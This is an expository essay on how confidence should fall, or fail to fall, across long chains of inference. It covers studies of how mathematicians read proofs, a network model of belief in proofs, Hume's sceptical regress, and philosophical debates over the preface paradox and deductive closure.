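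A direct test would have to ask people separately how confident they are in each step and in the whole chain, so that they don't count the same doubt twice. It would also have to vary the chain's length while keeping the time people spend on it constant. The theories predict different results for ten steps that each deserve a confidence of 0.95. The product rule gives a chain confidence of 0.60, averaging gives 0.95, and treating each accepted step as settled gives close to 1. Someone who judges by how long the reasoning takes or how easy it feels would become less sure of the same ten steps if the experimenter slowed them down.

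The moving-dots task could be adapted into a first version of this test with few changes. People in that task already rate how sure they are that a pair of answers is right, and the experimenters control how hard each judgement is. Extending the pairs to runs of four or eight judgements would show whether the ratings keep falling as fast as the product does.

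## How do skilled reasoners judge a long argument?

If practice can teach people to sense doubt building up along a chain, mathematicians should have learned to do it, because they spend their working lives writing and checking long arguments. A mathematical proof is a chain of inferences from axioms (basic assumptions) and earlier results to a theorem, and any reader can miss an error on any line.

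Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, calculate that if people make one error in every thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error, because 0.999 to the 693rd power is about one half. This reasoning goes back to David Hume. Mathematicians still believe theorems with much longer proofs, though some freely admit to making mistakes. Henri Poincaré wrote that he was "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes".

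### How long is a proof?

The puzzle depends on what counts as a step. Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook, contains 475 claims by Viteri and DeDeo's count. A version written for Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, contains 174,597, or nearly 400 for each of Euclid's. At one error per thousand steps, the chance of no errors is 0.62 for the Greek text and practically zero for the Coq version, although both prove the same theorems. An error rate therefore means little unless the size of a step is specified. One error per thousand of Euclid's claims corresponds to about three per million of the smaller Coq steps.

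Ordinary proofs fall between these two scales, because their writers leave gaps for the reader to fill. In 2020 the logician Jeremy Avigad examined how such proofs can be reliable. A reply, *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022), values Avigad's observations of what mathematicians do but objects that he wavers between treating an ordinary proof as a formal derivation with some parts abbreviated and treating the work of turning it into a formal derivation as creative. If that work is creative, a reader who fills a gap is doing new reasoning and can make new mistakes, and counting the printed lines doesn't give the true length of the chain.

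### Flawed proofs of true theorems

Mathematicians can believe a theorem without believing every line of its proof. Davis (1972) and Hanna (1991) estimated that half of all published proofs contain logical errors, but they thought that most published theorems are true. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) concludes that someone could be 50 percent sure that a given published proof is valid throughout and more than 90 percent sure that its theorem is true.

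The first figure is a chain confidence and the second is a conclusion probability. For both to be right, the theorem must be true in at least 80 percent of the cases where the proof has a flaw, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. That is far above the 11 percent Theron found for language models' mathematics. The difference is probably real, even though Davis and Hanna were estimating. Mathematicians are usually convinced a statement is true before they try to prove it, and someone can often repair a faulty step in a published proof. But a wrong number in the middle of a calculation usually ruins the answer.

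### How mathematicians say they read

Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine tenured mathematicians at an American research university and combined their answers with Weber's earlier interviews with eight others. They describe three ways mathematicians become confident in a proof.

One way to judge a long argument is to trust other people. Two of the nine mathematicians said they assume that proofs in journals are probably correct. Weber and Mejia-Ramos also describe a mathematician who thought Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, must be right. The mathematician reasoned that other experts would have found any mistake and that Perelman's earlier work had been reliable.

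Another way is to read line by line. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that a reader "intuitively and implicitly" gives each step a probability, and the product rule then gives the probability that the whole proof is valid. The reader then looks for the weakest steps and works on those. For example, if a proof has nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.90, the probability that the whole proof is valid is 0.82. Checking the weak step until it reaches 0.99 raises the total to 0.90, whereas making one of the other steps certain raises it only to 0.83.

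The mathematicians sometimes check a weak step with examples instead of logic. All nine said working through examples increases their confidence in a proof. In Weber's earlier study, one mathematician doubted a step, tried it on a single example, and then accepted both the step and the whole proof. An example can't prove a general claim, but it is evidence from outside the chain of inferences, so it can reveal a mistake the reader would miss by following the author's reasoning again.

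The third way is to step back and ask whether the main methods would work. One of the nine said that he does not always check every step, even when he referees a paper, because if the main idea works, the details probably will too. A proof of a hundred lines may use only five methods. If readers multiply their confidence in each part, one who is 98 percent sure of each method arrives at 0.90 for the whole proof, while one who is 99 percent sure of each line arrives at 0.37. The two differ because the first is judging whether someone could write a correct proof with these methods, and a small slip does not count against that.

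In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs: further evidence from a survey study*, Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians in leading American departments, who largely agreed with the interview findings. But neither the interviews nor the survey measured anyone's confidence in a step or in a whole proof, so it is still a hypothesis that mathematicians judge a proof by multiplying their confidence in its steps.

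### Where their eyes go

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded readers' eye movements because people often describe their own thinking wrongly. At Loughborough University in England, 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students read six short arguments on a screen and judged whether each was a valid proof, while cameras hidden in the screen tracked their gaze.

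The two groups took about the same time overall, but the students spent 55 percent of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45 percent for the mathematicians. The mathematicians spent longer on the words that carry the logic. They also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with about 53 times for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

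Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for missing reasons. Proofs often leave out the reason why one line follows from another, so the reader has to supply it and decide whether it holds. One of the six arguments is meant to prove that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relies on the false claim that any number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. For example, 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it.

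For this argument, Inglis and Alcock counted how often a reader looked from a line back to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where the text needed an unstated reason than where it did not, and students did it 5.0 more times. Part of the gap between the groups may arise because mathematicians looked back more often everywhere. Still, the experts' extra effort went into the links between one line and the next, and a reader's confidence in each step comes from those links.

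In the 2014 survey, 92 percent of mathematicians agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof for its structure before reading it closely. Eye-tracking showed no sign of this. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but she had not done so.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos objected that these proofs were too short to need skimming. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore asked ten mathematicians each to bring a research paper they were planning to read. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the mathematicians read for 17 to 65 minutes. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. None of the ten readings met this definition.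 Five mathematicians read more or less straight through, and three read straight through and then went back to certain parts. If 92 percent of mathematicians really skimmed in this sense, finding no skims among ten readings would be almost impossible. Inglis and Alcock accept that mathematicians may use the word for something slower and might call a whole hour's reading a skim.

Experts in other fields also struggle to explain their own judgements. Professional chicken sexers, who sort day-old chicks by sex, are right more than 98 percent of the time but apparently can't say how they do it. Each chick takes a single judgement rather than a chain of them, but if mathematicians do track their confidence through a long argument, asking them may not reveal how either.

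### Disagreement over short proofs

Experts are much better than students at noticing a broken step. Weber (2008), in *How mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof*, describes an experiment in which eight undergraduates at first did no better than chance when they judged four arguments, and another in which only six of 13 mathematics students rejected a flawed proof. Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians were unanimous about the three arguments with clear mistakes, but split over the other three:

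| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 (clear mistake) | 0 | 8 |

The first four arguments concern the same theorem, that if the square of a whole number is a multiple of 3, then so is the number itself. The third gives no reason for moving from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is true because 3 is prime, but it is almost the whole theorem, so whether to accept it depends on how much an author may leave out. Mathematicians judging the fifth argument faced a similar question, and one said that it was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions.

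Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found the same kind of split in a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, which asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were also more confident than those who accepted it.

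The product rule would predict that difference in confidence. A reader who is 95 percent sure of having found a fatal flaw can be just as sure that the proof is invalid, but a reader who is 95 percent sure of each step must be less sure that the proof is valid, because every step has to hold. This is the nearest thing to evidence that mathematicians feel accumulated doubt, but it is indirect, since the same result would appear if stricter readers were simply more confident people.

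Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five short arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical arguments were valid, but disagreed about one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. They knew that many colleagues might not share their view of those two.

These results suggest that mathematicians become skilled at judging single steps. They leave open whether mathematicians can estimate how much doubt remains after a long series of steps that each look correct. Skill in a subject does not guarantee this, since physicians studied by Tversky and Kahneman, judging cases in their own field, overestimated how likely combinations of symptoms were.

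### Two routes to the same conclusion

A long argument can deserve more trust than the product rule suggests if its conclusion has more than one line of support. Viteri and DeDeo credit the mathematician Terence Tao with the point that a proof combining two independent lines of reasoning can survive a counterexample to one of them. An earlier version of their paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), gives a formula for the gain.

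Suppose each step fails with probability e, and an argument has 2k steps in a row. The argument fails if any step does:

P(one long path fails) = 1 − (1 − e)^(2k)

Now suppose the same number of steps form two separate paths of k steps, and either path is enough to establish the conclusion. Both must fail before the conclusion loses its support:

P(both short paths fail) = (1 − (1 − e)^k)²

With a 1 percent error rate, one path of 100 steps fails 63 percent of the time. A path of 50 steps fails 39.5 percent of the time, so two independent ones both fail only 16 percent of the time. The benefit grows as the steps become safer:

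| Error rate per step | One path of 100 steps fails | Two paths of 50 steps both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 85% |
| 1% | 63% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.24% |

A second path helps little if the reasoner makes many mistakes, because both paths will probably fail. At one error per thousand steps, a second path cuts the risk of failure by a factor of 40, partly because each path is shorter. If both paths needed the full 100 steps, with a 1 percent chance of error at each step, both would fail 40 percent of the time.

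Independence matters as much here as it did in Adams and Levine's telephone survey. If both 50-step paths also rely on one shared result that has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the risk rises from 16 to about 20 percent, and adding more such paths can never bring it below 5 percent. A reader judging a conclusion with several supports should therefore look first for what the supports have in common.

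The same arithmetic applies to the people who check a proof. If each careful reader had an even chance of spotting a fatal error, ten independent readers would all miss it only about once in a thousand times. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, argues that mathematicians' confidence can't come from the formal derivations that supposedly lie behind ordinary proofs, because nobody knows how long many of those derivations would be. Pelc thinks that confidence comes instead from a social process and can change over time. The argument doesn't apply to theorems with machine-checked proofs, but it describes how most mathematicians come to believe most theorems.

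Readers are often not independent, however. Someone who assumes that a journal's referees have checked the details adds nothing to the check. Greiffenhagen, who studies how referees check mathematics papers, contrasts them with researchers, who pick out key passages looking for useful ideas. A thousand researchers reading this way may leave a routine lemma almost unchecked, unless one of them needs it.

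### A reader who looks both ways

Viteri and DeDeo build a model of how a reader could become almost certain of a long proof while doubting every step. They treat a proof as a network that links each claim to the claims it uses and the claims that use it. Support can travel both ways along a link. A reader who believes the premises has reason to believe what follows from them, and a reader who finds a result plausible has some reason to think the steps leading to it are right. Viteri and DeDeo call this backward reasoning abduction. It may help a person come to trust a proof, even though the proof itself runs only from axioms to theorem.

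At any moment, the imaginary reader regards each claim as either true or false. The reader begins with a mild bias towards belief, typically marking each claim as true with probability 0.75. The reader then keeps returning to claims one at a time, ten times each on average, and compares each with its neighbours:

- If most of the neighbours disagree with the current verdict, the reader changes it.
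- Otherwise the reader usually keeps it, but changes it with a small probability that depends on how many more neighbours agree than disagree.

If D is the number of neighbours that agree minus the number that disagree, and e is the error rate of a single step, the probability of a change works out as

P(change) = x^D / (1 + x^D), where x = e / (1 − e)

Suppose a claim rests on two others, one of which the reader believes, and supports two more, one of which the reader believes. Then D is zero, and the reader changes the verdict half the time. When more neighbours agree, the verdict quickly becomes stable:

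| Agreeing minus disagreeing neighbours | Chance of a change, 10% error rate | Chance of a change, 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

A reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of time they spend regarding it as true. A claim supported by one neighbouring claim is only as reliable as the single step connecting them, while a claim supported by three is far more reliable than any one of those steps.

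The formula behind this rule comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Viteri and DeDeo chose it because it makes few assumptions, and they do not suggest that mathematicians carry out the calculation.

### The jump to near-certainty

In physics, such systems can change suddenly, as water does when it freezes. Viteri and DeDeo find a similar jump in belief, which they call an epistemic phase transition. When the error rate per step is high, the reader stays unsure about the theorem. As the rate falls past a critical point, which they estimate at roughly 10 percent, belief in the whole network rises steeply towards certainty.

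The jump happens because a claim's influence weakens along each path to a distant claim, but the number of paths grows with distance. In the two-state chain, each link multiplies the influence by 2r − 1, where r is the probability that the link is right. For r = 0.9, this factor is 0.8. If the number of separate paths between two claims doubles with every extra step, their combined influence is multiplied by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per step, so it grows with distance. For r = 0.7, the combined factor is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the influence shrinks with distance. The threshold between the two cases is r = 0.75. This is a rough estimate, because real paths overlap and their number doesn't double exactly at each step. A single chain can't produce the jump, because it has only one path between any two claims.

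Viteri and DeDeo then checked whether real proofs have enough paths. They extracted networks of claims from 48 proofs written in Coq, including those of the Pythagorean theorem and the Four Colour Theorem, and built five more by hand from proofs written for human readers. Most claims in these networks rely on only a few others, but some support hundreds of times as many claims as the average. These heavily used claims create many routes between distant parts of a proof.

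With a 1 percent error rate, the model's belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 for 36 of the 48 machine-checked proofs, and above 0.999 for 21 of them. The reader was therefore usually surer of the theorem than of any single step. The table compares some of the networks with the product rule, counting each claim as one step:

| Text | Claims | Belief in the final theorem | Chance that no step fails |
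|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's *Elements* (Greek text) | 475 | above 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Herstein's *Topics in Algebra*, a textbook | 280 | 0.957 | 0.06 |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 0.941 | 0.24 |
| Orlik and Strauch, a research paper in algebra | 61 | 0.951 | 0.54 |
| Four Colour Theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | 0.989 | practically 0 |

The last two columns differ because one gives the probability that the conclusion is true and the other gives confidence in the chain of inferences leading to it. A conclusion can be true even when the chain contains an error, as in the flawed proofs of true theorems that Davis and Hanna discuss.

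Wiles's proof gets the second-lowest figure of all 53 texts, although mathematicians have no real doubt about the theorem. Viteri and DeDeo explain that Wiles, writing for experts, did not mention common results every time he used them. The model measures only the links that an author writes down, so it leaves out many that an expert reader knows.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave Viteri and DeDeo a similar account of how certainty feels. In his view, the steps of a proof lead mathematicians to a point from which the result looks obvious, and after that they may no longer need the steps. Once they have absorbed the result, he said, they are "not multiplying out probabilities of an oversight in each step".

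### Modules, and errors that spread

Disbelief can spread through a network of claims as easily as belief. If one doubtful claim could undermine everything linked to it, a reader would have to judge a whole proof at once. Viteri and DeDeo find that real proofs limit this spread because their claims form modules, groups with many links between their members and few to the rest of the proof. In Euclid, for example, one module contains results on solid figures and another contains the properties of odd and even numbers.

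In the model, the claims in a module tend to change together. Flipping all of them from true to false is far easier than flipping the same number of claims scattered across the proof. A reader can therefore become sure of one module while still doubting the others, and a failure in one module does not necessarily affect the next. Avigad had earlier suggested that modules let people settle parts of a proof separately.

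Modules also help to explain Tao's distinction between local and global errors. A local error breaks one step, and someone who knows that area can usually repair it without changing the overall plan. A global error undermines the plan. The product rule counts either kind as a failure of the chain, but mathematicians treat them differently. When group theorists were working on a very long classification of algebraic structures, some were known for routine mistakes that annoyed their colleagues but left the overall proof intact.

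Viteri and DeDeo suggest that an error in the middle of a dense module is probably local, because the surrounding claims have other support, while an error at a bottleneck, where one claim joins two modules, is more likely to be global. In the redundancy example, the shared result behind both paths is a bottleneck. A reader with limited time would therefore do better to check the bottlenecks than to spread the effort evenly.

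This advice is plausible but untested. The mathematicians in the eye-movement studies mostly worked through neighbouring lines in order, and nobody checked whether they slowed down at the bottlenecks.

### When trust in the conclusion backfires

In Viteri and DeDeo's model, a reader who grows more confident in backward reasoning can become less sure of a theorem, an effect they call the abductive paradox. For the Four Colour Theorem, they held the reliability of forward steps at 0.9 and raised that of backward steps from 0.5. Belief in the theorem first rose to more than 90 percent, but it began to fall when backward reliability passed about 0.99 and was below 90 percent again at 0.9999.

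A very strong backward link, from a theorem to the claims that support it, carries doubt as well as belief. Suppose a reader relies heavily on whether a theorem looks plausible and briefly finds it too strange to be true. That doubt spreads to every claim beneath the theorem. Support from the axioms is too weak to overcome it, so the reader decides that there must be a mistake somewhere and rejects the proof. Results that share premises also stop supporting one another, because influence now travels only from conclusions back to premises.

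Too much trust in forward reasoning causes similar trouble. A reader who relies only on deduction and comes to doubt one early claim will doubt everything built on it, and can't count the plausibility of the later results in that claim's favour. This reader reasons much like someone who applies only the product rule.

### What the model leaves out

Viteri and DeDeo show that the networks in real proofs would let a particular kind of reader become nearly certain, but they did not measure any mathematician's beliefs to find out whether mathematicians are that kind of reader. Some support for backward reasoning comes from research on students, who sometimes accept a proof only after seeing examples, and from the interviews in which all nine mathematicians said they use examples.

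The model also does not show that the certainty is justified. Its rule treats true and false alike, so the network strengthens whatever lean the reader starts with. A reader who began with a bias of 75 percent towards disbelief would tend to settle on near-certain rejection. Even the axioms start out uncertain and gain some of their support from the results that depend on them.

That circularity resembles the way Schum and Martin's students counted agreeing witnesses twice. In the model, a claim supports its neighbour, which then supports the claim in return, without adding anything new to the argument. Viteri and DeDeo accept that this would beg the question if offered as an argument, but they think it may still be useful because it directs a reader's attention to places where the results do not make sense.

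A false proof could therefore produce the same jump. A theorem with a hidden error may lead to many reasonable-looking results, which would make the error look safe. Something like this happened with a famous theorem about the corners, edges and faces of solids. Some steps were so obviously true that mathematicians overlooked gaps in more basic claims. Viteri and DeDeo say that a test would require a collection of invalid proofs, so that their networks could be compared with those of valid ones. Without that test, a reader can't use the feeling that everything fits together to tell a good proof from a bad one.

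*Epistemic phase transitions in mathematical proofs* was published in revised form in *Cognition* in 2022. The revision keeps the model and the 48 machine-checked proofs, and the results for those proofs are almost identical. It adds the example of a reader weighing one claim and the link between bottlenecks and global errors, and it separates more clearly what a proof establishes from how a person comes to believe it. It drops the redundancy formula but keeps the idea behind it.

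The preprint also had four texts written for people, and the revision has five. The revision adds Herstein's textbook and the paper by Orlik and Strauch, and drops Spinoza's *Ethics*, a seventeenth-century work of philosophy in the style of Euclid. The *Ethics* was the only text outside mathematics. It had 572 claims and the lowest belief of all, 0.906. Both versions suggest that ordinary arguments may gain certainty in the same way as proofs, but the published version's evidence comes only from mathematics.

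## Should confidence fall with every added step?

A reader who ends up surer of a theorem than of any step in its proof may be reasoning well or badly, and measuring the reader's confidence can't show which. That depends on how doubt about one's own reasoning should affect a belief, which philosophers have long disputed. The most extreme view is that such doubt should destroy the belief completely, and the best-known argument for it comes from David Hume.

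### Hume's regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that the rules of arithmetic are certain but people misapply them, so anyone relying on a calculation should ask how often their calculations have been right. A clerk whose totals for long columns have been right 95 times in 100 should be about 95 percent sure of the next total. Hume thinks short sums can't be certain either, because a long sum consists of additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. Nelson (2024), in *Hume's "Of scepticism with regard to reason" and the Degeneration of Knowledge*, notes that commentators disagree about whether the argument applies to truths that people grasp at once.

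So far the clerk has lost five points of confidence. But the clerk's estimate of their own reliability could also be wrong. Checking it takes a third judgement, about how well the clerk estimates reliability, and checking that takes a fourth. Hume holds that each new judgement, even a favourable one, must weaken the original belief further, because it is only probable itself. He concludes that nothing of the belief remains in the end, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum".

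This regress differs from the doubt that builds up along a chain of inferences. The villager who worried about bread added steps between the storm and the shop, while the clerk adds doubts about a single sum. If Hume's argument worked, a one-step inference would deserve as little confidence as a hundred-step one.

Hume did not expect his argument to convince anybody. He says that nobody has ever sincerely doubted everything, because nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe. He could find no error in the argument, and took its failure to persuade as evidence that belief is closer to feeling than to thought. In his account, the first check or two affect a person, but later ones take so much mental strain that they lose their force. The observers who rated their confidence in their own confidence ratings partly fit this account, since on average they did worse with each layer.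 But that experiment measured how good the higher judgements were, not how strongly people felt them.

### Where the regress breaks

Hume's claim about finite objects is false. Suppose the clerk's first doubt is 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, the next 1.25 percent, and so on, each half the size of the one before. The clerk's confidence after every possible check is

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.903

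The doubts add up to 10 percent, and the total loss of confidence can't be more than their sum, so the clerk's confidence never falls below 90 percent.

One reason to expect the doubts to shrink like this is that the second check concerns only the size of the first correction. If the clerk took off five points and may have misjudged that figure by up to half, the second correction is at most 2.5 points, and the third concerns only those 2.5. Hume's conclusion would follow if the doubts stayed the same size, since confidence would then shrink as it does along a chain of equally doubtful steps. But Hume is wrong to claim that belief disappears however small each reduction is.

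He also assumes that each doubt lowers the estimate. Schechter (2013), in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, calls the regress fallacious partly because people need not think their confidence is more likely to be too high than too low. A clerk who puts their reliability at 95 percent might be right 92 percent of the time, or 98 percent. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 95, so doubt about the figure makes it less precise without lowering it.

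The reply does not work for the first correction, because someone who starts out certain can only become less confident. The clerk should therefore still drop from 100 to 95 percent. A clerk with evidence that people in general overrate themselves should lower their confidence further, but that evidence justifies only one more adjustment.

Even if the regress ran to its end, it would leave the clerk in what Hume calls a "total suspense of judgment", rather than convinced that the total was wrong. Similarly, after passing through Laplace's long line of witnesses, a report is as probable as it was before anybody spoke.

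Hume's own examples suggest how confidence can recover. He says that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof, but that the mathematician's confidence grows with each rereading and grows more when friends approve. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of error, so chain confidence is 0.37. A second reading would catch 80 percent of errors and raise no false alarms. If it finds nothing, confidence rises to 0.82, and another clean reading raises it to 0.96. These figures assume that each reading is as likely as the last to catch an error that earlier readings missed. Confidence should rise much less if a tired reader keeps missing the same error.

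Further reasoning can raise confidence if it tests steps already taken. Reasoners who merely remind themselves that they are fallible don't test any step, and they need to allow for their fallibility only once.

### Closure and the preface

The part of Hume's argument that survives is that any actual piece of reasoning carries a risk of error. Philosophers usually discuss this risk through a principle called closure. Under this principle, a person may believe whatever they competently deduce from beliefs they are entitled to hold. In Schechter's version, the person must also remain entitled to those starting beliefs throughout the deduction.

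Closure is hard to give up. Smith (2020) points out in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure* that without it, a person should sometimes believe each claim in a series but not all of them together, and it's unclear how anyone would do that. Someone who marked every claim on a list "true" but hesitated over "all of the above" would seem not to understand the word "all".

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an everyday case in which closure seems to fail. An author believes every statement in their new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author admits in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. Each belief is sensible, but the statements in the book and the one in the preface can't all be true.

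The product rule explains why an author can sensibly say in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent claims and the author is 99 percent sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.05. Under closure, however, the author is still entitled to combine the claims and believe that the book has no mistakes.

Makinson's tentative solution is that each of a person's beliefs can be rational even when the whole set isn't. On this view, the author's beliefs are each rational but the set isn't, so the author would have to change something to hold a rational position. Makinson calls this implication "perhaps unwelcome" and doesn't say which belief the author should give up.

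Many philosophers respond by moving from belief to degrees of confidence. According to a review of *Putting Logic in its Place* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, David Christensen holds that logic governs how confident people should be, not all-or-nothing belief. An author can be 99 percent sure of each claim in a book and only 5 percent sure that the whole book is true without being inconsistent.

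People still need to say what they believe. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* surveys several accounts of how belief relates to confidence. On one account, believing something just means being confident of it above some threshold. Closure then fails for any threshold below 1, because several claims can each be above the threshold while their joint probability is below it. Some philosophers set the threshold at 1, which preserves closure but leaves people with few beliefs about anything uncertain.

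Other philosophers keep closure and reject the preface's claim that the book contains errors. They say that a record of past mistakes entitles the author to believe that the book very probably contains errors, but not that it does. Smith admits that this view has a serious drawback, because closure then entitles the author to believe that the book is free of error.

A newer version of the paradox rules out this solution. An omniscient and truthful referee tells the author that one claim in the book is false, so the author now knows for certain that the book contains an error. Smith replies that the author should stop believing the claims with the least support and keep the rest. He imagines meeting an expert on primates and telling her three supposed facts, one from an encyclopedia, one from a newspaper and one overheard in conversation. She says that something he said is wrong but is called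 away before saying what. It would be reasonable for him to drop only the overheard one.

The arithmetic partly supports Smith. If the three facts had independent probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, the expert's remark would lower them to about 0.96, 0.80 and 0.19. The weakest claim loses the most probability, as he suggests, but the newspaper's claim also becomes doubtful.

Smith's rule gives an odd result when every claim has equal support. In an example he mentions, a patient reads letters in an eye test and then hears that one answer was wrong. If there were 100 equally clear letters, each answer would still have a 0.99 probability of being right. But because no answer has less support than the others, under the rule the patient would no longer be entitled to any of them.

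### One premise and many steps

The preface paradox needs many premises, so a philosopher might hope to save closure for deductions from a single premise. Adams's limit seems to support this. A conclusion that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as that premise, so risk cannot build up from one conclusion to the next.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, argues that the risk comes from the reasoner. Competent reasoners sometimes make mistakes, and the chance of a mistake adds to the chance that the premise is false. In her example, a woman believes that she will be about 175.9 cm tall in a week, and deduces that she will be between 175 and 176 cm. She has taken a hormone with a 10 percent chance of making her grow at least a centimetre, and she has a 10 percent chance of deducing something that doesn't follow. The chance that neither happens is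 90 percent of 90 percent, or 81 percent.

Suppose that knowing something requires a method that avoids error in at least 90 percent of similar cases. The woman's premise passes that test, so she knows it. She deduces the conclusion correctly but still does not know it, because it is false or badly deduced in almost a fifth of similar cases.

The problem can arise even when the premise is certain. Lasonen-Aarnio also imagines a chain that starts from a known mathematical truth, carries a slight chance of error at each step, and is long enough to make a false result likely. She concludes that closure for one premise and closure for many face the same problem, so philosophers should give up both or revise both. To revise them, she suggests requiring that the total risk from the premises and the deduction stay small.

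Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is about the actual chance of error, while Schechter's is about how confident a person should be. Schechter asks readers to imagine a thinker who performs a very long series of simple deductions, each from the result of the last, without making a mistake. The thinker has no reason to suspect any particular step. But people know they make mistakes, so the thinker should think a mistake somewhere is likely and should not believe the conclusion. Since the thinker may rationally believe the premise but not the conclusion, closure must fail at some short, simple, correct step in between. Schechter attributes this failure to rational confidence dropping "ever so slightly" with each deduction.

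He finds the same worry in John Locke, who compared knowledge from a long proof to a face reflected from one mirror to another, growing dimmer each time. Laplace made a similar comparison with panes of glass. Schechter thinks Locke was wrong about what weakens with each step. If every deduction is correct, the last conclusion fits the world as well as the first premise does, but the thinker has less right to assume that every deduction was correct.

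One objection is that Schechter confuses two levels. The philosopher Timothy Williamson says of the preface paradox that evidence of one's own fallibility can stop a person from knowing that they know something without stopping them from knowing it. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), he keeps closure even for many premises and accepts that people sometimes know things that are objectively improbable. He does so by holding that knowledge requires safety from error rather than a low probability of error, and that safety does not work like a probability.

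Schechter answers with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to turn and then learns that, at this altitude, they probably have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing. The pilot is in fact thinking clearly and has the right answer, but it would still be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking. Schechter concludes that doubt about one's reasoning can undermine the belief it led to. Someone on Williamson's side could reply that the pilot should check even if they know the answer, because a mistake would be so dangerous. Schechter thinks this reply is incomplete, because a pilot who turns without checking seems to go wrong in what they believe as well as in what they do.

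Another objection draws on the philosopher David Lewis's argument that a consumer magazine that rated itself as less reliable than a rival would be telling its readers both to follow its advice and not to. Perhaps a person's basic rules of reasoning can't coherently support distrusting those same rules either. Schechter replies that the main worry in a long deduction is misapplying a good rule, and a person can trust a rule completely while doubting that they followed it.

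Doubt about one's own reasoning is hard to fit with the standard picture of an ideal reasoner, because probability theory requires certainty about every logical truth. Yet Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, points out that even a thinker who never errs might be unsure that they never err. Schechter suspects that a suitably modest thinker has to be slightly incoherent, though he is unsure of this radical view.

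### Is the risk in the deduction harmless?

*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* contains separate replies to Lasonen-Aarnio and Schechter. The reply to Lasonen-Aarnio uses an imaginary logician, Beth, whose rival has secretly put a chip in her brain. Whenever she starts a deduction, the chip has a 90 percent chance of making it go wrong. One morning the chip fails to switch on, and Beth reasons as well as ever from something she knows. She seems to know the conclusion, although she was very unlikely to deduce it correctly.

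The explanation is that Beth was lucky to reason well, but once she had done so it was no accident that her conclusion was true. Similarly, an employee who happens to overhear his boss planning to fire him knows that he will lose his job, because his evidence is good even though he got it by luck.

The case works against an argument based on actual chances because Beth knows nothing about the chip. It doesn't show that people who know their own error rate can ignore it. If Beth learned about the chip before reasoning, she would be in the pilot's position and should doubt her conclusion.

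According to the reply to Schechter, a thinker at the end of a very long deduction does have reason to suspect a mistake and may not be entitled to the conclusion, but the entitlement is lost between the steps. In its example, Sue deduces B from A, then C from B ten years later, and continues this way for seventy years. At each step she may be as entitled to the conclusion as to the premise, but over the next ten years she forgets how the deduction went and can no longer be sure she did it correctly. If the steps are a second apart, the losses are tiny, but they add up over enough steps.

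Closure requires only that a person lose no entitlement in the act of deducing, so it survives. But Sue's confidence should still fall as her chain grows. Neither Schechter nor his critic denies this, but they disagree about the cause. The memory explanation seems weakest when someone has just completed a step and already has reason to doubt it, as the pilot does. The defence leaves open whether such immediate doubt would count against closure.

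### Dwindling probabilities

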